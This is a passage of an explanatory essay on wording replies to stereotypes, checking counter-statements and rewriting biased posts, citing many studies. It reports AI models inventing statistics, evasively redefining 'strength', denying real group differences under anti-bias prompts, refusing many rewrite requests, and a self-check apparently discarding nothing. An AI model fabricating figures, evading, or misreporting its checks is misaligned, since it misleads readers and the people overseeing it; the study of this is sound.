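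Participants had to choose one gender, so those who thought the two were equal had to guess, and people with no bias would be expected to split evenly. Participants also rated their confidence. When Chestnut and Markman weighted the answers by confidence, the benefit of naming both genders in the subject was no longer statistically significant for maths but remained clear for verbal ability. The difference between the two comparisons is the stronger result, as it appeared on every measure.

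Most people don't regard such comparisons as biased. In a third experiment, 384 adults rated single sentences from −100 (definitely not biased against the first gender mentioned) to 100 (definitely biased). The comparisons averaged −44, sentences with a joint subject −71, and sentences openly asserting inequality 55. Human reviewers who check replies for bias would therefore probably approve "girls are as good as boys", and a model trained on their judgements might do the same.

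Later work found that many readers resist the implication. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises four experiments that Holmes, Doherty and Flusberg published in 2022. Participants read the maths summary, made their choice, and then copied out the part that had influenced them most. About 70% cited the statements of equality. The wording affected these people less than it affected the rest, and often had no effect on them.

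The 2026 paper repeated the test with 597 adults. Among those who did not cite the statements, 77% favoured boys after reading "girls do as well as boys", compared with 35% after "boys do as well as girls". Among those who cited the statements, the figures were 51% and 29%. The wording still affected this group, but the usual phrasing, "girls do as well as boys", left them almost evenly split, whereas the other group strongly favoured boys.

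Someone could cite a statement without noticing that it is slanted, simply because it reports that girls and boys did equally well. To check for this, Holmes and colleagues separately tested whether people could pick up the implication. People who did better on this test were more likely to favour whichever group the summary had used as the standard. Those who had cited the statements did no worse than the others, so they apparently hadn't missed the implication.

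Another experiment compared children from Wyoming and Montana, whom people had judged about equally good at maths. The wording had an effect again: 65% favoured Montana when it was the standard, and 43% did when Wyoming was. The effect was similar for people who cited the statements and people who didn't. Holmes and colleagues conclude that readers discount the implication when they recognise a stereotype in it, but they admit the evidence is indirect. The researchers did not assign people to notice the wording. In the 2022 experiments, those who cited it were more often women and politically liberal, so they may have been less inclined to favour boys anyway.

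These results suggest the comparison is less risky in a forum reply than the 2018 experiment implied, but they give no reason to use it. Readers who resist the comparison probably needed the reply least.

### Repeating a claim in order to deny it

Some philosophers worry that any direct denial helps to keep a stereotype in circulation. Lepoutre (2019), in *Can “More Speech” Counter Ignorant Speech?*, gives the example of a public figure who asserts that "Xs are lazy parasites". If someone answers "Xs are not lazy parasites!", the conversation is even more clearly about whether Xs are lazy parasites. Mary Kate McGowan compares such replies to trying to "unring a bell". According to Robert Simpson, it is easy to make an association salient but hard to make it less so, because rejecting it means mentioning it.

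This argument concerns what people pay attention to and feel free to debate, and doesn't show that a denial makes more people believe the stereotype. Middlebury's *Two Harms of Hate Speech and the Limits of Counter-Speech* makes that stronger claim. It warns that people who read "Mexican immigrants are not rapists" tend to forget the "not", and that a claim can seem true just because it is familiar. Repetition does make claims feel more familiar, but later fact-checking experiments have often failed to find that corrections backfire for this reason. A common recommendation now is to state the false claim once, clearly marked as false, so that readers know what is being corrected. Most of those experiments tested factual myths, so they are only indirect evidence about stereotypes.

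The Zarpies studies also suggest that repetition isn't the main problem. "No, this Zarpie has striped hair" repeats the trait and even confirms it for one individual. "No, that's not right about Zarpies", one of the denials in *Form Over Content*, doesn't mention the trait but keeps the generic form. Children held stronger essentialist beliefs after denials of the second kind. These studies measured essentialism rather than belief in the trait, but repeating the trait didn't cancel the benefit of narrowing the claim.

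Replying is harder when the stereotype is only implied. The remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified. A reply that disputes this belief has to spell it out, including for readers who hadn't noticed it. Leaving the belief unstated avoids drawing attention to it, but the reply may then address only the literal remark about standards.

Lepoutre recommends positive counterspeech, which asserts something true that is inconsistent with the false claim instead of negating it. Rachel Fraser (2023), in *How to talk back*, quotes his example of a reply to the claim that Xs are lazy, "Xs help support the NHS" (Britain's National Health Service). The reply doesn't mention laziness, so it avoids making the stereotype more salient. But it is also a generic, so it keeps the assumption that Xs are a kind with a shared character. Nor is it strictly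 inconsistent with the claim that Xs are lazy, because generics allow exceptions and a hostile listener can accept both. Stating how many health workers are Xs would avoid that assumption and make the reply harder to reconcile with the stereotype.

Rachel Fraser (not the Fraser of the anti-stereotype studies) is sympathetic to counterspeech but thinks salience is the wrong explanation for why it can backfire. She points out that Lepoutre sometimes treats a stereotype as an association and sometimes as something more. Associating salt with pepper involves no claim, but people draw conclusions from stereotypes, so stereotypes must have content that can be true or false. If she is right, a reader can pay close attention to a stereotype while rejecting it, and making it salient need not strengthen it. Lepoutre answered this objection in *Discursive optimism defended* (2023).

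A positive statement is still a good default when a true and relevant one is available, if only because it gives readers something to believe in place of the stereotype. The case for avoiding repetition is clearest with slurs. Lepoutre notes work suggesting that they keep their bad effects even when used in a denial.

### Checking a draft

The following checks are sensible precautions, but their effect on adults reading model-written replies is unknown. The evidence for them comes from sentences that people wrote or spoke, and much of it comes from studies of children. Rhodes and colleagues note that most studies of generics and essentialism have used children from better-off, majority-race families in the US.

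1. **Look for general claims about the group, including flattering ones.** They aren't always plurals, as "a boy doesn't cry" shows. Replace the claim with an individual, a specific finding or a wider category. Adding "most" or "many" may not help much, because Rhodes and colleagues report that adults often misremember such sentences as generics. Adults don't seem to do this with "some".
2. **See whether one group is the standard for the other.** If so, put both in the subject. "Too", "also" and "even" deserve a second look for the same reason, although Chestnut and Markman didn't test them.
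3. **Count how often the reply repeats the stereotype.** Once is enough, without slurs, and something true should follow.
4. **Make sure the reply still disputes the remark.** "This woman is good at science" passes the other checks, but it is also the kind of counter-example that people explain away.

Here are three faulty replies with possible rewrites.

| Faulty reply | Problem | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
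| "Girls are just as good as boys at maths!" | Boys are the standard | "A 2008 study of test scores from about seven million US pupils found that girls and boys did equally well at maths." |
| "Immigrants aren't lazy parasites, they're hardworking!" | Repeats the insult, then adds a new generic | "Some people work hard and some don't, wherever they were born." |
| "Women are held back in science." | A generic that leaves the cause vague | "Caltech took only men as undergraduates until 1970." |

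The first rewrite uses the research that Chestnut and Markman's participants read about. It names both genders in the subject, and it is easier to check because it limits the claim to test scores.

The second wording avoids the insult but is less forceful, because someone who thinks immigrants work less on average can agree with all of it. Disputing that belief would require employment figures for immigrants and for people born in the country.

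The third version makes a university and what it did the subject of the sentence, instead of women. It helps explain why there are fewer famous women scientists without conceding that women are worse at science. Most adults would probably have understood the original as a remark about unfair barriers, so this rewrite matters more in a classroom than on a forum.

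## Checking that a reply is true

A reply can follow all the advice about wording and still contain an invented statistic. In 2023, Fraser and colleagues studied ChatGPT's replies to 18 stereotypes. They first judged whether each reply was believable, partly because they expected that most readers wouldn't check. The only claim they found hard to believe was that women are less likely than men to provide unpaid care for relatives. They then checked the facts and the examples of real people as well as they could, and about 40% were wrong or impossible to verify.

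A claim that nobody can verify may still be true. ChatGPT wrote that "9.3% of Jewish households live in poverty", which could be true or false depending on the country, the year and the poverty line used. ChatGPT rarely cited a source that would have settled such questions. The share of plainly false claims was therefore probably lower than 40%.

One reply to "Muslims are terrorists" shows that a figure can do harm even if it is literally true. The reply said that "less than 0.1%" of Muslims have been involved in terrorism, citing a study by the University of North Carolina. The judges accepted it as believable because of the words "less than", but some later rated it very poorly because the figure seemed far too high. There are about two billion Muslims, so 0.1% would be two million people. The citation may be a garbled version of real work, since Charles Kurzman, a sociologist at that university,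 has published counts of American Muslims involved in violent extremism. A reader who looked up the university and found his name might wrongly conclude that the figure was sound.

Fraser's team advised against using ChatGPT for counter-facts and counter-examples, and suggested general statements if ChatGPT couldn't produce reliable statistics. Such replies would be safer, since a line like "Plenty of people are bad at science, whatever their gender" contains almost nothing that could be wrong, but they would also be weaker.

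### What search and newer models change

In 2023, ChatGPT answered from what it had learned in training. Current assistants can search the web and link to the pages they used, and they make fewer factual errors. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model's answers with web search were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o.

Search had not removed the problem as of 2025. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published that October, journalists in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found major accuracy problems in 20% and serious sourcing problems in 31%. Neither result is about replies to stereotypes, and both come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. A current model with search would probably do much better than 40%, but how much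 better it would do on this task is unknown.

Search also brings a different risk, because a model can find a page that repeats a bad figure. One example is Ministral's unsourced claim, quoted earlier, that women "reinvest 90%" of their earnings in their families and communities. Development campaigns have repeated this figure for years, so a search would have found plenty of pages to cite. Citing one would make the reply look better sourced but no more accurate.

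A moderator checking a counter-fact therefore has to ask several things:

1. Does the source exist, and does it contain the figure?
2. Did the people who produced the figure collect the data, or did they copy it from somewhere else?
3. Which people, place and year does the figure cover, and how does the source define what it counts?
4. If the figure is right, does it contradict the remark?

The statement that women earn about half of US science and engineering bachelor's degrees passes the first two checks, since it comes from official statistics. It has a problem on the third because the official category includes psychology and the social sciences, where women are a majority. In engineering alone, women earn only about a quarter of the degrees, and a sceptical engineer who knows this may decide that the person replying is being dishonest. "Women earn most US biology degrees" is narrower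 and easier to defend. Both versions are weak on the fourth check, since neither measures ability.

People still do much of this checking, as in the assisted counterspeech project described earlier. That seems right for replies that rely on figures.

### What a truthful reply can assert

A reply can deny something true even if every fact it cites is correct, so checking each fact isn't enough. Fraser and colleagues deliberately included some stereotypes with a statistical basis, such as "Swedish people are blonde" and "men are stronger than women", along with baseless ones such as "Muslims are terrorists" and rules such as "men should never cry". The table gives one of each, with a reply based on ChatGPT's output and a possible alternative.

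| Remark | Type of claim | ChatGPT's reply | A truthful alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Muslims are terrorists." | False | Fewer than 0.1% have been involved in terrorism | "That's false. Almost no Muslims have anything to do with terrorism." |
| "Men are stronger than women." | A real average difference, stated as a generic | Strength comes in many forms | "On average, yes, by a lot. But this job has a lifting test, so let everyone take it." |
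| "Men should never cry." | A rule | Men cry 6 to 17 times a year on average | "Why not? Who is worse off if a man cries at a funeral?" |

A reply to a false claim can simply deny it. It doesn't need a number, and a poor number is worse than none.

The reply about strength is the most evasive of the three. The speaker obviously means physical strength, but ChatGPT changes the meaning of the word. A truthful reply has to acknowledge that men are physically stronger on average. It can then dispute how widely the difference applies (some women are stronger than some men), what it is relevant to (few jobs need the strength of a typical man), or what follows from it (an employer can test applicants instead of guessing).

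A rule like "men should never cry" calls for a value judgement, so the reply can't be true in the way a statistic is, but it can be worded openly as a judgement. Some rules also imply a factual claim that can be checked. For example, "Poor people should work harder", another of the 18 stereotypes, suggests that poor people don't work much, which can be compared with employment figures.

The remarks that are hardest to counter attach a false conclusion to a real statistic. Someone defending "Black people are less intelligent", which was on the list of inaccurate stereotypes, might cite the gap in average scores between Black and white Americans on some standardised tests. A reply that denied the gap would be false, and the speaker could easily show that. The speaker's mistake is to treat a test score as a measure of inborn intelligence. The gaps on the main US school tests narrowed considerably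 in the 1970s and 1980s, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. A model told only to "counter the stereotype" may deny the gap as well as the conclusion, and so discredit the part of its reply that was right.

### The dispute over stereotype accuracy

Some psychologists think that remarks with a real statistical basis are common. The best-known is Lee Jussim, who set out the case in *Social Perception and Social Reality* (2012). In the studies he relies on, people estimate something about a group, and researchers compare the answers with a census or another good source. In a 1978 study, for example, people estimated what percentage of Black Americans, and of Americans in general, had finished high school. Their estimates were fairly close to the official figures, and their errors tended to understate the difference. Across studies of beliefs about race and gender, estimates and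 real figures often correlate above 0.5, which is high for social psychology. Jussim accepts that beliefs about national character mostly don't match personality test results, and that people exaggerate how far apart political opponents are.

Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian replied in *Are stereotypes accurate?* (2017) that these studies measure the wrong thing. They argue that most stereotypes are generic beliefs, not beliefs about percentages. As with mosquitoes and the West Nile virus, a person could accurately estimate how many members of a minority commit crimes and still believe that the minority "are criminals". On this view, an accurate estimate doesn't show that the stereotype is accurate.

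The experiments on generics described earlier partly support Jussim, because people judged generics mostly by how common the trait was. But when people heard a generic, they assumed the trait was more common than it had to be for them to accept the statement. A speaker with an accurate estimate could therefore give listeners a very inaccurate one just by stating it as a generic.

Bian and Cimpian seem to be right about forum remarks, which are nearly always generics. Jussim's evidence is still a good reason not to assume that a remark is baseless just because it is a stereotype. A reply can usefully address both points by asking the speaker for a number: "What share of women do you think are bad at science, and what share of men?" The answer would replace the generic with an estimate that data could contradict.

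### How large the difference is

A correct claim about group averages can still be nearly useless for judging individuals if the difference is small. Suppose two groups take a test, and the scores in each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The standardised difference, d, is the gap between the two averages divided by that standard deviation.

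Pick one person at random from each group. Let X be the score of the person from the lower-scoring group and Y the score of the other. In units of one standard deviation, X − Y is also normally distributed, with an average of −d and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the person from the lower group does better is therefore

P(X > Y) = Φ(−d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

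| d | Chance that the person from the lower group scores higher | Share of the lower group above the higher group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 31% |
| 2.0 | 8% | 2% |

If two groups' averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations, a randomly chosen member of the higher group will score above a randomly chosen member of the other group 56% of the time. A reply that "there's very little difference" would be fair. If the averages differ by 2.0 standard deviations, which is roughly the difference in upper-body strength between men and women, this happens 92% of the time. A reply that denied a difference of that size would mislead readers and lose the argument.

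Small average differences can matter more at the extremes. Suppose a course admits only people who score at least two standard deviations above the lower group's average. With d = 0.2, about 2.3% of the lower group and 3.6% of the higher group would qualify, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. "There's very little difference" would be a poor answer to a remark about who gets onto the course. This example assumes that both groups' scores are equally spread out, but real groups can differ in spread as well as in average.

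Neither the formula nor the table covers causes. In countries where families used to send only their sons to school, older men read much better on average than older women, and schooling explains the gap. A reply can truthfully deny that the gap comes from women's nature, but not that it exists. Biology explains much of the difference in strength between men and women, so a reply that denied any natural basis for that difference would be false. But an average, whatever its cause, doesn't determine how strong a particular woman is.

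### Models that deny real differences

Developers have spent years training models not to stereotype, and some of that training seems to have taught models to ignore real differences too. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, open with some examples. Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis and recommended Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. Claude answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. (Facts like this can change. The US Army adopted a single standard for both sexes in combat jobs in 2025, so the right answer now depends on the job and the date.)

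Wang's team trace part of the problem to how researchers measure fairness. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. StereoSet's 50% target, for instance, rewards a model for having no preference, whether or not the groups differ.

They therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half the questions have a right answer that depends on the group, and for the rest the right answer is that the groups are alike. Four sets are about facts. One question asks whether Togo or Sierra Leone had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010, or whether the two were about equal. Another asks which group a synagogue could legally limit its search for an executive director to, and the right answer is Reform Jews. The other four sets are about values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet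 to a costume party.

Two scores summarise the results. Difference awareness is the share of questions on which the model picks the right group when the groups really differ. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct picks divided by the sum of those picks and the times the model picked a group when the groups were alike. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and random guessing gives a third.

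The two scores can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model picks the right group 600 times out of 1,000 and wrongly reports a difference in 300 of the 1,000 questions where there is none. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/900, or 0.67. An instruction to avoid bias then makes it pick a group less often, so it picks the right group 400 times and reports a false difference 100 times. Contextual awareness rises to 400/500, or 0.8, while difference awareness falls to 0.4. Counting only the false differences would make the instruction look successful and hide the drop in difference awareness.

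The team tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b did best on existing fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues tested four prompts like "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" on three of the larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. This is the most important result for counter-statements. Models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to say that neither sex was. The exception was a set of questions about asylum, possibly because the prompts made models more likely to grant it to one group than to refuse both.

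This is good evidence that a general warning against bias can make a model less truthful, but it has limits. The drops were smaller on factual questions than on questions about values, where people can reasonably reject the "right" answer. One of the prompts also told the model that "it is NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics". That prompt was written for decisions about individuals, such as loans, and a model that ignores sex after reading it is partly following that instruction. The models are also two years old, and multiple-choice questions may not predict how a model writes a reply.

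In further tests, Wang and colleagues found that prompting models to pay more attention to differences raised their difference awareness but lowered their contextual awareness, so the models identified more differences that weren't there. For factual questions, the researchers suggest letting the model look up the answer.

Another 2025 test, *Fact-or-Fair* by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues, tests the two aims against each other. For each of 19 real statistics about groups, some questions ask for the fact itself, and others ask the model to guess something about a person, where it shouldn't apply the group's average. Huang's team prove a trade-off between their scores for factuality and fairness. Intuitively, a model that always names the likelier group can't also spread its answers evenly across groups. But the trade-off applies within a single question. A model can report unemployment rates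 correctly when asked and still decline to guess which of two strangers is unemployed, and a good counter-statement often needs to do both.

Models can also be biased towards answers that contradict a stereotype. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024), Raluca Fulgu and Valerio Capraro asked GPT models to guess who had written 40 phrases, half with masculine stereotypes and half with feminine ones. The models attributed masculine phrases to women more often than feminine phrases to men. For example, ChatGPT consistently attributed a badly spelt sentence about loving football to a girl or woman. GPT-4o mini's anti-stereotypical answers on BBQ, mentioned earlier, are similar.

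These results don't show how often such leanings make a counter-statement false. The risk is probably higher than in ordinary use, because asking for a counter-statement implies that the remark is wrong. A prompt could reduce the risk by asking the model to decide first whether the remark is false, partly true or a rule, and by allowing it to concede a point. Concessions cause problems if the model is rewriting the remark instead of answering it, because the rewrite also has to keep the speaker's meaning.

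### The US rules on "truth-seeking" AI

Concern about overcorrection became US policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

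The order gives some of the same reasons as Wang's team. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, and criticizes "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex". But they differ on values. In Wang's questions, some extra efforts to recruit underrepresented groups count as right, while the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model ideological.

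The truth-seeking principle is mostly sensible for a system that answers stereotypes. It would rule out the invented statistics and the evasion about strength. The neutrality principle is harder to apply. "Caltech took only men as undergraduates until 1970" is a fact, but an official could see a reply that attributes the shortage of women scientists to "systemic sexism" as ideology, even if there is evidence for it. Any answer to "men should never cry" is a value judgement. The order allows judgements that the user has prompted, so disputing a remark at a moderator's request would probably comply with the principle, but disputing it unprompted might not.

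That December, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo that repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for system prompts, results of bias tests and accuracy scores. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

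Critics have attacked the rules as too weak and too vague. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) welcomes their aim but objects that they let vendors evaluate their own models and require agencies to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's group and others had complained to OMB about xAI's Grok, citing conspiratorial claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denial talking points, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. The rule itself becomes partisan if officials enforce neutrality against only some vendors.

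Hickok also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual, but this seems too strong. A model with search can compare a claim with a source, and an agency can measure how often the model's answers are right without knowing how the model reaches them.

Vendors objected to guaranteeing that AI models are neutral, which they couldn't control. An industry coalition told the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, that contractors can't generally "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, a data company that sells access to other firms' models, asked the GSA to withdraw its proposed rule.

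The GSA instead softened the contract clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the version in effect from 19 October 2026 no longer bans partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or makes outputs less truthful. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The clause applies until the GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking.

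Will reports mixed reactions in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert, said "Hallelujah" and thought the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that officials could call any content they disliked "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought even the accuracy wording left some room for political pressure, though less than before.

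The order's two principles remain in force. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon told its buyers that complying with them was mandatory and gave them template contract language, as Harper reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). These rules don't bind a forum that uses a model to answer its members, but a developer that sells one model to everyone may well train it with them in mind.

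Accuracy is the easier of the two principles to test because answers to Wang's questions about occupations can be checked against employment statistics, while there is no comparable reference for "unsolicited ideological content." A vendor could publish its scores on Wang's questions with and without its instructions to avoid bias.

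## Keeping the speaker's meaning when biased text is rewritten

If a forum posts a reply to "women are bad at science", readers can compare the remark with the reply. If the forum's software instead changes the remark to "some people find science hard", the new sentence is true and inoffensive, but it appears under the name of a poster who never said it. Other members would think better of the poster than they should, and they couldn't dispute the original because they would never see it.

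How much a rewrite may change depends partly on who approves it, since people who run their own drafts through a rewriting tool can reject suggestions that miss their point.

### An early neutralising model

Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, collected about 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an editor made them more neutral. In a sample of 500 pairs, about 12% involved assumptions about a demographic group. For example, "a lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity" became "lead programmers often spend their careers mired in obscurity". The edit removes the assumption that programmers are men and keeps the point about obscurity, but it also weakens "usually" to "often", which wasn't needed to make the sentence neutral.

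They trained two systems on the pairs in which the editor had changed or deleted a single word. The one that gives users more control works in three steps:

1. A detector estimates the probability pᵢ that each word i is biased, having learned from the words that editors changed.
2. An encoder represents each word in its context as a list of numbers, hᵢ. The system adds a learned list v in proportion to the detector's estimate, so that h′ᵢ = hᵢ + pᵢv.
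3. A decoder writes the new sentence one word at a time. It can copy words from the original, and the added v tells it which ones to change.

Training minimises

L = −Σ λᵢ log p(wᵢ | original sentence, earlier words) + c

where the wᵢ are the words of the Wikipedia editor's version and c discourages repetition. The weight λᵢ is 1.3 for words that weren't in the original and 1 for the rest. Without the extra weight, the model could do fairly well by copying, because the two versions share nearly all their words. Nothing in the formula measures meaning separately, so the model learns to preserve meaning only as well as the editors did.

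Crowd workers then compared original and edited sentences without knowing which was which. They rated the difference in bias from −2 to 2, where a negative number means the edit was less biased. They also rated the change in meaning from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

| Version | Bias | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Three-step system | −0.47 | 1.00 |
| Single network that detects and edits together | −0.42 | 0.76 |
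| Wikipedia editors | −0.55 | 1.13 |

Among these three, the versions that removed more bias also changed the meaning more, and the human editors' versions changed it most. The raters agreed only modestly about meaning (alpha = 0.33), so the smaller gaps may not matter. BLEU, an automatic measure of word overlap with the editor's version, had almost no relationship to the raters' scores for meaning.

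The system's best-known example changes the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" to "John McCain described as an unprincipled politician". "Exposed" implies that he is unprincipled, while "described" means only that someone thinks so. The change is an improvement if the charge is an opinion, but "exposed" would be the right word for a politician whom investigators had caught taking bribes. The system couldn't distinguish these cases, and Pryzant and colleagues suggested adding fact-checking. In another test, a user could pick the word to change, and picking "massacre" turned "the Lapa massacre" into "the Lapa incident", which reads smoothly but omits that people were killed.

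### What newer models do

*LLM in the Loop* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to rewrite hateful social media posts, instructing it to remove the hate and keep the meaning. The model refused 4,103 of the 11,905 posts, and a second prompt recovered only 474 of those, so about 30% were never rewritten. Some of the refusals were probably reasonable, because a post that is entirely hateful has no other meaning to keep.

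A classifier judged 98% of the finished rewrites non-toxic. Their average similarity in meaning to the originals was 0.74, where 1 means identical. The similarity score means little alone, as two crude methods show. Copying every post unchanged scored 1.00, but only 31% of the copies passed as non-toxic. Deleting the toxic words scored 0.96, and 65% of the results passed.

The same researchers compared GPT-4o mini with people at rewriting posts that were toxic but not necessarily hateful. A small model trained on the human rewrites scored 0.85 for preserving meaning, while one trained on GPT-4o mini's rewrites scored 0.70 but wrote more fluently. Yuan and colleagues call the two sets of rewrites comparable in quality, which seems generous if the purpose is to represent what someone said.

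The safeguard against distortion also looks weak. GPT-4o mini checked its own rewrites for lost meaning and remaining toxicity, and the pipeline was supposed to discard any that failed. But the size of the final dataset, 8,276, is exactly 11,905 posts minus 4,103 refusals plus 474 recoveries. Unless the refusals include rewrites that failed the checks, the pipeline apparently discarded none.

*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady et al., 2026) does somewhat better on fidelity but leaves much of the bias in place. Radwan and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to find biased phrases in a text, explain the problem and write a neutral version. GPT-4o mini judged the results on 175 biased sentences from the news. It estimated that the larger model removed about 61% of the bias and the smaller one 58%, and it scored their fidelity at 4.18 and 4.09 out of 5. The rates of fabricated content were 3.6%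 for the larger model and 5.3% for the smaller, which is high for a tool that edits other people's words. Radwan and colleagues recommend that a person review the output.

Results for larger models look better, but the main measure is again similarity. In *AraDetox* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini rewrote offensive Arabic posts, and each model's rewrites had an average similarity of about 0.92 to the originals. *AraDetox* treats this as evidence that the rewrites kept the meaning. However, its similarity model, E5, often scores even unrelated texts above 0.7, so 0.92 is weaker evidence than it seems.

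Similarity scores can miss changes in meaning when a system tones down emotional language. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) compares a moderate setting of such a system with a stronger one. Average similarity between the original and the rewrite was nearly the same, at 0.846 and 0.827. A second model checked entailment, meaning whether one text must be true if the other is, and found it in 95.1% of pairs at the moderate setting but 27.8% at the stronger one. Few of the other pairs were contradictions. The paper attributes the drop to supplementary text added at the stronger setting, which the checker counted as new information. Such additions may be harmless in a consumer notice, but in a rewrite of someone's post they attribute to that person things they didn't say.

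None of these experiments isolates stereotypes, and current frontier models probably rewrite text more faithfully than GPT-4o mini. But better models won't solve the whole problem, because some of the instructions conflict. The prompt in *Text Detoxification* (2025) includes instructions to remove "biases" and "discrimination" while "preserving the original viewpoint and emotional tone". A model can't do both when it rewrites "women are bad at science", because the viewpoint is itself the bias.

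*Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar difficulty. It trains a rewriter to avoid outputs that keep the bias, lose the meaning, or do both. But if a sentence contains only a stereotype, no rewrite can remove the bias and keep the meaning.

### Three rewrites of one sentence

Two sentences mean roughly the same thing if each entails the other. The table applies this test to three rewrites of "women are bad at science". Its answers follow from the definition of entailment. An entailment model might give different answers, particularly because there is no agreement on what makes generics, such as the original sentence, true or false.

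| Rewrite | What it keeps | Does the original entail it? | Does it entail the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantified: "Some women are bad at science." | The group and the trait | Yes | No |
| Attributed: "Some people say women are bad at science." | The whole claim, without the speaker's support for it | No | No |
| Opposite: "Women are good at science." | The group and the subject | No, they conflict | No, they conflict |

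All three would probably get high similarity scores, since they share most of their words with the original. The opposite could easily score higher than the attributed version, because it changes only one word, and words like "smart" and "stupid" can have similar embeddings (see the section on anti-stereotypes).

The version quantified with "some" is true, but almost nobody would dispute it, and the poster meant more than that. Changing "some" to "most" would bring it closer to the poster's view, but would keep the stereotype and assert a proportion the poster may not have had in mind. A version that states the opposite makes the poster argue against their own opinion.

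Attributing a claim to someone can be accurate or misleading, depending on where the attribution appears. In a report, a moderator should write "The poster says women are bad at science." But if the software published "some people say women are bad at science" under the poster's name, it would make the poster seem to be reporting other people's view, when they had stated it as their own.

All three rewrites fail the two-way test, and a rewrite that did pass, such as "women are no good at science", would keep the stereotype. A forum would do better to reply to such a sentence, remove it openly or ask the poster to revise it.

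Rewriting works better when the stereotype is incidental. "My sister failed physics because, like all women, she's bad at science" could become "My sister failed physics because she's bad at science". The original entails the new version, so the rewrite adds nothing, and it removes only the claim about all women. Testing whether the original entails the rewrite therefore suits this task better than testing for entailment in both directions, as long as someone also checks what the rewrite left out. "Some women are bad at science" would pass the one-way test too, even though it omits the speaker's main point about the sister.

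### Translation, summaries, quotation and fiction

An accurate translation of "women are bad at science" has to be sexist too. Suppose someone complains about this remark, made in Spanish, to a moderator who reads only English. A softened translation would hide the reason for the complaint, and the moderator might side with the wrong person.

Ordinary machine translation seems to keep most stereotypes intact. For *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), native speakers checked 100 documents translated into Chinese and 100 translated into Japanese, half of them stereotypical and half anti-stereotypical. They rated 90% of the Chinese translations and 79% of the Japanese ones fully faithful, the top rating.

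Translation can also add a stereotype that the source doesn't contain. English "doctor" leaves the person's sex open, but German normally requires a choice between "Arzt" and "Ärztin". *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) found persistent gender bias in most of the German translation systems it tested, although GPT-4o mini did better than the traditional ones. Systems sometimes ignore the context, too. In an example from *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), the English sentence made it clear that a mechanic was a woman, but only 43 of 128 Spanish translations used the feminine form. A debiasing method raised that number to 55 in Spanish, and from 72 to all 128 in Ukrainian.

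Here, removing the stereotype makes the translation more faithful. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) states the aim well in its subtitle, "Remove Stereotypes and Keep Factual Gender". When the source doesn't indicate the person's sex, a system can offer both the masculine and feminine forms instead of guessing.

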